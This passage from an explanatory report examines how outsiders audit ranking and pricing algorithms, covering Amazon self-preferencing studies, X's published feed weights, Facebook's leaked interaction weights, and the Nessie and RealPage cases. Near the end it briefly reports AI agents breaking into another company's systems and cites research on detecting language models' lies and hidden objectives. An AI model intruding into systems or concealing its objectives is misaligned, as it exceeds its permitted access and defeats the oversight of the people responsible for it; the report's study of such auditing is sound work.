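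*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) used the same kind of test and found almost the opposite. Of its eleven samples from three countries, only one showed even weak favoritism, and in some others independent sellers' products ranked higher than their characteristics justified. Different products and controls could explain the disagreement, but a rank test can't show which set of controls is complete.

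### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

An auditor can also use a browser extension to change what shoppers see, and so learn something about how much products appeal to them, which she can't observe directly. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), 1,579 Americans chose products on Amazon for a wish list, knowing that they might receive one of them. The extension hid Amazon brands from a random third of the participants and hid an equal number of randomly selected products from another third. The rest saw the normal site.

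When the extension hid a product, everything below it moved up, so a product that Amazon had placed tenth might appear eighth for one shopper and tenth for another. Amazon had given the product the same rank in both cases, so if shoppers choose it more often in eighth place, the difference measures the effect of position. The researchers estimated that position accounts for only about half of the relationship between a product's rank and how much shoppers want it. The other half reflects qualities that Amazon's ranking captures but the researchers' data do not.

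The researchers then used the shoppers' choices to estimate each product's hidden appeal and repeated the rank test. Amazon brands ranked about six positions higher than products with the same visible characteristics, and accounting for hidden appeal reduced the gap only to about five. This is the best evidence so far that Amazon's search results favor its own brands, though the estimate of hidden appeal comes from choices on a wish list, so it can't account for returns.

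Amazon can favor its own brands without sacrificing shoppers' interests. In the researchers' model, moving Amazon brands down by five or six positions made shoppers worse off by about 0.3 percent, or a cent per search, because some shoppers strongly prefer these brands. Suppose 20 of 100 shoppers would each gain $2 from finding the house brand first, and the other 80 would each gain 30 cents from finding a rival first. Putting the house brand first would give shoppers a total gain of $40 rather than $24, even though most prefer the rival. An auditor who compared average appeal could therefore see what looks like favoritism whether the ranking served shoppers well or served Amazon's profit.

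The welfare estimate depends on a model of demand and covers only the short run, so it leaves out any effect on which new products independent sellers develop. Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after the research was complete.

### What changed in October 2023?

Auditors can avoid some of the problem of hidden appeal by watching for sudden changes. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, ran 100 searches a week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024, and collected more than 8 million listings. In September 2023, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, and the European Union designated it a "gatekeeper", a status that bars it from favoring its own products in rankings. In October, the advantage of Amazon's brands over similar products shrank from about 30 positions to about 20. Other common brands,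 such as Logitech and Philips, kept their usual positions.

Each of these gaps is the sum of favoritism and hidden appeal. Shoppers' opinion of Amazon's batteries and towels presumably didn't fall sharply in one month, so the change of 10 positions must come from the ranking. But the level of favoritism remains unknown. If hidden appeal raises Amazon's brands by 20 positions, Amazon favored them by 10 before October and not at all afterwards. If it raises them by 30, the earlier ranking was fair and the later one put them 10 positions too low.

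In March 2024, Amazon told European regulators that its ranking models don't distinguish between its own products and those of others. Waldfogel points out that if this was true at the time, Amazon must have favored its brands before the change. The same change occurred in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, so it wasn't an adjustment to European law alone.

About three quarters of the change came from which Amazon products appeared among the first 150 or so results. Amazon had withdrawn some of its brands that year, but Waldfogel's analysis of which products appeared counted only those still on sale. The number of Amazon products fell by about half in roughly the top 30 places and changed little in lower places. Amazon may have lowered a bonus in the score, but removing reserved slots near the top could have had much the same effect.

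### Who gets the "buy" button?

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and software chooses which of them gets the sale when a shopper clicks "buy now". This choice has an advantage over search results for an auditor because the product is identical, so its hidden qualities can't explain which seller wins. The sellers can still differ in price, delivery and reliability, and any of these could explain the choice.

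*Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) collected data on more than 75,000 of these contests in India, the United States, Germany and France. Amazon, or in India a seller it partly owned, won more than 80 percent of the contests it entered. The Markup had found that Amazon was the default seller for only 40 percent of products with several sellers, but that figure includes products that Amazon itself didn't offer.

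A high win rate could mean that Amazon makes the best offers, and Amazon maintains that its choices reflect what customers prefer. To test this, Dash and colleagues showed 200 people the competing offers for 60 products. The participants chose Amazon or its partly owned sellers in 31 percent of cases, whereas Amazon's software had chosen those sellers in nearly 80 percent. The gap is too large to dismiss, although the participants weren't spending their own money and could judge a seller's reliability only from the ratings on the page.

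Those ratings were themselves biased, because Amazon can remove delivery complaints from the record of a seller that uses its delivery service, but not from that of a seller that ships independently. After the researchers restored the removed complaints, participants picked Amazon or its partly owned sellers as their first choice only about half as often. If the software that picks the default seller uses these ratings, it could favor Amazon's partners even with a formula that treats every seller alike. An auditor who found that formula in the code might then wrongly conclude that the system was neutral.

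### Favoring its own products or maximizing profit?

A marketplace can also rank for profit without favoring its own products. Reimers and Waldfogel show that if a platform takes the same share of revenue from every product, the ranking that maximizes sellers' total revenue also maximizes the platform's own revenue. In that case *ψ* is zero, and neither test would reveal anything.

Advertising can make it more profitable for a marketplace to rank a rival's product above its own. Suppose 5 in 100 shoppers would buy whichever charging cable appears first. The marketplace earns $3 on each house cable, or $15 per 100 shoppers. It earns a $1.50 commission on each rival cable, or $7.50 per 100 shoppers, but the rival also pays $1 for each of 10 clicks on its ad. Putting the rival first therefore earns the marketplace $17.50. Paid placements held the top position in 59.7 percent of The Markup's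 searches.

In *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues examined how Amazon uses such space on its Indian site. They collected recommendations from the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries, and found that the "sponsored" lists favored Amazon's brands significantly more than the lists of what other customers had viewed. They treated the lists of viewed products as an unbiased baseline, although sponsored listings also influence what customers view. Amazon told Congress that it decides how to use its space mainly by what customers will find helpful, and that it gives up advertising fees when it shows its own products. Whether giving up those fees is profitable depends on their size and on Amazon's margins, and the researchers didn't have data on either.

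A more direct test would be to find a change in *M* that leaves the product the same, such as a higher commission on one category. If products in that category then rose in searches where they compete with products from other categories, the score would probably include the marketplace's profit. But sellers might raise their prices to cover the commission, which could lower their products' ranking and hide the effect.

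## What has inside evidence shown that outside audits could not?

Outside auditors have had to estimate or assume the numbers that matter most, such as a marketplace's margins or a feed's weights. Some of this information has come out in a few cases. X has published ranking code several times, a former Facebook employee leaked internal documents, and two government lawsuits describe pricing tools at Amazon and RealPage. These sources vary in reliability. A code release contains only what the company chose to include, leaked documents reflect what some employees knew or believed at the time, and a complaint contains allegations that a court may never test.

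### The weights X has published

Twitter first published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the most revealing part of the release was the formula for weighing likes, replies and other reactions. The formula wasn't in the code because Twitter adjusted the weights often and stored them elsewhere, so it had to publish them separately. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

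Summaries of the release differ on the units. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author 75. Bekavac and Mayer put these at 27 and 150 likes. The figures for answered replies match if a retweet was worth two likes, but an ordinary reply would then have been worth 13.5 retweets, not 27. Twitter changed the file soon after publishing it, which may explain the discrepancy.

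In January 2026, X released the code of a new ranking system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise to repeat this every four weeks. The release left out the training data and, "for security reasons", the weights. In May, X (2026) added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run. The weights followed on August 13. Antipov (2026) lists the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

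| Predicted action by the viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply's weight had fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. An outsider could easily have missed the change. In the earlier example, post B outranks post A whenever a reply counts for more than three likes, so B ranks first with either weight. To notice the change, an auditor would need posts whose order depends on it. Suppose a viewer has a 20 percent chance of liking one post and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, but a 4 percent chance of liking a second post and a 2 percent chance of replying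 to it. The second post ranks higher only if a reply counts for more than 16 likes, so the change would have moved it from first to second. But the auditor would have to know the predicted probabilities to choose such a pair or interpret the switch.

Outside audits got the general form of the objective right. Milli and colleagues' survey suggested that Twitter effectively ranked for engagement. A later study of X reached a similar conclusion, according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026). The published formula confirms that X adds up predicted reactions.

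X's score also contains penalties whose size no audit had measured. Kaplan and colleagues found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button reduced unwanted videos, but a negative weight in the score was only one possible explanation. X's score does include such a weight. X therefore ranks for engagement but subtracts points when it predicts that a post will annoy the viewer.

### How much does each reaction count?

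Social Media Today inferred from the weights that X's algorithm focuses mainly on getting people to share posts. The weights alone don't show this, because the software multiplies each one by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action. If a typical viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.05 percent chance of copying its link, liking adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score and copying the link adds 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01.

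Some users also concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight on reports, 234, is 468 times the weight on likes, 0.5. X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day. A viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so a smaller weight on reports would hardly affect the score. If the chance of a report is 0.004 percent, the report term subtracts about 0.009 (234 × 0.00004), less than half of what the like term adds.

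A weight therefore combines how much X values or dislikes a reaction with a correction for how rare it is. To separate the two, an auditor would need X's predictions for a representative sample of posts. The order of the feed also depends on how much each prediction varies between posts. If the chance of a like ranges from 1 to 9 percent, likes can change a post's score by up to 0.04. If the chance of a copied link ranges from 0 to 0.1 percent, copied links can change it by up to 0.02, even though their weight is 40 times as large.

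*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk through the August code, describes how X then adjusts the total with a bonus for people who follow each other. The bonus raises the weight of a reply to their original posts from 5 to 20. This adds 0.30 to the score of a post with a 2 percent chance of a reply, but only 0.015 to one with a 0.1 percent chance. The bonus therefore mainly favors friends whose posts the viewer is likely to answer, while an auditor who saw friends' posts near the top might infer that X favors friends in general.

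Other adjustments reduce scores. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third keeps 43.75 percent, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25 percent. X also multiplies the scores of replies and reposts from followed accounts by 0.75, the same factor it applies to posts from strangers. The software may then rearrange posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable content. An auditor who assumed that the ranking model alone set the order on the screen could mistake this protection of advertisers for a preference in the ranking score.

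### What is missing from the code?

Bekavac and Mayer audited an older release of X's code from 2025, which contains about 615,000 lines. They worked backwards from the finished feed to find what determined each post's place. At 13 points, running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. All 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, which would give every post a score of zero. The code therefore showed which reactions X predicted but not which it rewarded.

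The code shows part of how a paying subscriber's reply is ranked for a viewer who doesn't follow the subscriber. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, an external model predicts 15 reactions, and two default factors of 0.75 reduce the score to 56.25 percent of its original value. Without the model and the weights, a reader can't calculate the original score.

Reading the code can also mislead, because some of it may be obsolete. X's repository still contained three pipelines from 2023 that its main feed no longer used. They refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who didn't check whether the current feed could run this code might have reported those filters as X's current policy.

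The August 2026 release supplied the weights and the code that X uses to train its ranking model, but the data it included for experiments was synthetic. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide, says the release still lacked the live model's trained parameters, the advertising auction and the prompts for the language models that label posts. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But a ranker trained on synthetic reactions can't show which posts real people would see. Narayanan notes that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

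Outsiders also need to know whether X runs the published code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to let third parties check this. Such a check would also have to cover the live settings, since X can override the defaults and give different groups of users different values.

X has also begun testing a tool that shows users the labels it has applied to their accounts and posts. X says it wants people to see "whether a platform is limiting their reach" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Users in the test can download monthly totals. If enough of them donated these files, researchers could check whether one political side received more labels than the other, but they would need X's logs to measure how much each label reduced views.

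### How can a trained model hide a preference?

In 2023, Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other viewers. Anyone who found those lines could see the preference, although Narayanan warned that doubling a score doesn't double the number of viewers. By 2025, the multipliers no longer ran. Instead, the software gave the author's subscription status to the model that predicts reactions, and the code doesn't show whether this raises or lowers a post's score.

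Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions match people's past reactions. Suppose the old multiplier put subscribers' posts near the top of the page, where people reply more often. A new model could learn that subscribers attract replies and keep ranking them highly after the developers had removed the multiplier. Hiding subscription status from the model might not help, because the model could learn to infer it from other traits, such as post length. Nobody would have decided to favor subscribers, and the code would contain no instruction to do so.

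John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that X's decisions are becoming less visible even to its own engineers. Gregor Wiedemann argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that a political slant no longer has to appear in the code, because a model can learn that angry posts hold people's attention. His explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the release that such a slant arose this way.

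*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X still adds up weighted predictions under the new model, so anyone can see what X rewards once it publishes the weights. The predictions themselves are hard to explain, but engineers can test them by running the live model twice on the same post and changing only the author's subscription status. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that researchers ask X for this comparison. The comparison would show how much the status matters, but not what in the training data gave it that effect.

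The 2025 code also provides evidence about the political tilt that auditors found. It allowed X's language model, Grok, to label posts as left, right or neutral, but no released filter, score or model input used the label. This is evidence that the ranking score had no explicit political term at that time. The predictions could still have been politically tilted, and services outside the release could have used the label.

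### What did Facebook's experiments add?

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions". Outsiders could detect some effects, such as the sudden drop in posts from publishers' Pages, but not the value Facebook gave each interaction. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later leaked documents that showed these values. Hagey and Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021 that a like had been worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Angry comments received the same values as friendly ones.

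The documents also clarified the business goal. Facebook had publicly said the change was for its users' well-being, but inside the company, employees discussed a worrying decline in how much people interacted on the platform. A feed audit could not have separated these motives, because both could have led Facebook to reward comments.

Facebook's experiments showed how much one of these weights mattered. In October 2021, Merrill and Oremus reported in The Washington Post that Facebook had cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were as active as before. Outsiders could have observed the change in posts, but they couldn't have changed one weight and measured its effect on activity across the platform.

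A company may therefore keep a term in its coded objective that does little for its business goal. An outsider who had correctly inferred the weight Facebook gave to angry reactions might have wrongly assumed that it needed angry users to keep people active. But the leaked documents are a selection, and they describe how Facebook ranked posts in those years, not now.

### What does the government allege about Project Nessie?

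In its 2023 complaint against Amazon, the Federal Trade Commission alleges that a program called Project Nessie predicted which of Amazon's price increases other online shops would copy. According to the agency, Amazon raised those prices, kept them high once its rivals had followed, and made more than $1 billion in extra profit. The agency also says that Amazon turned the program off during Prime Day and the holiday season, when it expected more public attention.

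Amazon says it designed Nessie to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned it years ago because it didn't work as intended. In September 2024, a federal judge allowed the claim about Nessie to proceed. At that stage, a judge asks whether the allegations would break the law if true, so the ruling doesn't confirm them. The court later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

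If the Commission is right, Nessie resembled the slow shop in Brown and MacKay's model, which charges more because it knows that a faster rival will follow. Amazon could have done this while maximizing only its own profit, without any agreement with its rivals. Scraped prices could show that Amazon raised a price and others followed, but a higher wholesale cost could cause the same pattern.

Nessie's logs could help show which account is right. If the Commission is right, the program should have raised prices mainly where it predicted that rivals would follow, even if the earlier price was profitable. If Amazon is right, the increases should be concentrated where price matching had pushed prices unusually low. Outsiders who had saved old prices could also use the dates Amazon switched Nessie on and off to compare the products it covered with similar ones it didn't, though prices also change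 during the holiday season for other reasons.

### What did the RealPage case reveal?

The Justice Department's 2024 complaint against RealPage drew on internal documents that Calder-Wang and Kim did not have when they studied rents. It alleges that the software used landlords' confidential data both to train its models and to calculate new recommendations. It also alleges that built-in limits held back price decreases more than increases.

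Such limits may also explain high rents. Suppose demand weakens and the rent that maximizes a landlord's own profit falls from $1,500 to $1,400, but the software can cut rent by only 2 percent at a time, so it recommends $1,470. An economist might infer from the extra $70 that the formula includes other landlords' profits, when it includes only one landlord's profit and the difference comes from the separate limit on rent cuts.

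The Justice Department also quoted RealPage's claim that its products helped landlords avoid "the race to the bottom in down markets". The quote is evidence of how the company sold its software, but it doesn't establish what the software optimized. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used pricing software charged less than similar ones nearby. The complaint concerns later years, so both accounts could be true of their own periods.

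RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. Besides the restrictions on data and price limits described earlier, the settlement requires RealPage to train its models only on confidential data at least a year old and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It also bars the company from modeling local differences within a state. If rents fall where many buildings use the software, the old design probably raised them. But the settlement changes the data and the limits together, so the fall wouldn't show which of them had raised rents. The settlement doesn't require RealPage to publish what its software maximizes.

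### What would each form of access add?

| Access to | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and other live settings | Which predicted outcomes the software rewards, and at what rate | How often each outcome occurs and whether the predictions are accurate |
| The training objective | What developers trained the model to predict or maximize | What else the model learned from its data |
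| Logs | What the software predicted, what it chose and how people reacted | What would have happened after a different choice, unless the software chose at random |
| Internal experiments | What changes when the company alters one part of the system | Why the company kept or rejected the change |
| Design documents | What employees meant the system to do | Whether it does so |

The three ad-delivery systems described earlier show why an auditor may need several kinds of evidence. An auditor who saw only the final scores could not tell the systems apart, since all three give women half the men's score. The predicted click rates would identify the system that halves women's scores by a rule, because its predictions are equal for men and women. To tell the other two apart, the auditor would also need the reactions of people shown the ad at random.

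*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) proposes a way to obtain relevance scores without seeing a company's code or its users' data. The auditor submits a test ad or post and a list of users whose gender or race she knows. The platform calculates how relevant the item is to each user, adds random noise and returns the distribution of scores. The noise provides *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that the results reveal very little about any one person.

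Noise makes small differences harder to detect, so the auditor needs more users. The fairness test that Imana and colleagues analyzed would typically require about 4 times as many, and never more than 6.34 times. The design removes the effects of rival advertisers and of who is online, which took years of work to control from outside. It doesn't explain why the platform scores two groups differently, and nobody had yet built it with a platform.

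Even full access to logs may not explain a pattern. Imana and colleagues point to an internal Twitter study which found that the algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. Twitter's researchers couldn't determine the cause, because the algorithm and its users influence each other.

How much access an audit needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: access to a model's inner workings, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. One test used 1,650 small models with known answers, and the networks had to estimate how differently each model treated two groups. More queries and larger networks helped more than seeing inside the model.

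A company may treat an auditor it recognizes differently from its ordinary users, so even accurate measurements can be misleading. For detecting lies by four large language models, one layer of internal data was crucial and further layers added little. Inside access mattered far more for detecting a developer who had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to another input.

None of these tasks required the auditor to recover an objective. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment that did. A team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that inside access can be decisive for recovering an objective, but one experiment on a language model is weak evidence of how much access a pricing or ranking audit would need.

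Inside access can also be too narrow to help. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could investigate only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. For a ranking system, the equivalent might be permission to read the code but not to run the live model on test posts.

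### What must companies disclose?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language. A platform might say that replies count for more than likes but not give the weights. An auditor can learn from this which terms are in the coded objective, but she can't narrow the range of possible weights any further than she could from outside.

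Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Auditors can compare this feed with the default, but they can't tell from the difference what is due to the algorithm's objective and what is due to errors in its predictions.

Data access under the law could reveal more. Regulators may require a large platform to explain the design and logic of its system, and approved researchers may request non-public data to study risks such as harm to elections or children. A procedure for these requests has been in place since October 2025. Bekavac and Mayer note that the law neither mentions nor excludes source code. They suggest requesting what they found missing from X's release, including the live weights and tests of the ranking model.

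Enforcement has so far revealed little about what X's ranking algorithm optimizes. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company €120 million over its paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers data, but the decision did not concern how X ranks posts.

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies that offer pricing tools or advice to describe their products as part of an inquiry into personalized prices. Its staff explained in a January 2025 summary that such tools could use a person's location or browsing behavior, but they used hypothetical examples, so the summary did not show what any particular shop was maximizing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the agency had also demanded information from Instacart. Internal test records could show whether Instacart assigned prices at random, as it says, and what it did with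 the results.

New York has required a more visible disclosure since November 2025. A company that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must generally display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A purely random price test doesn't need this label, so if the shop obeys the law, a shopper who sees two prices for the same headphones could learn something from whether the label appears. The label doesn't show which data the software used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. A shop would display the same words whether it charged loyal customers more because they will pay it or less to keep them.
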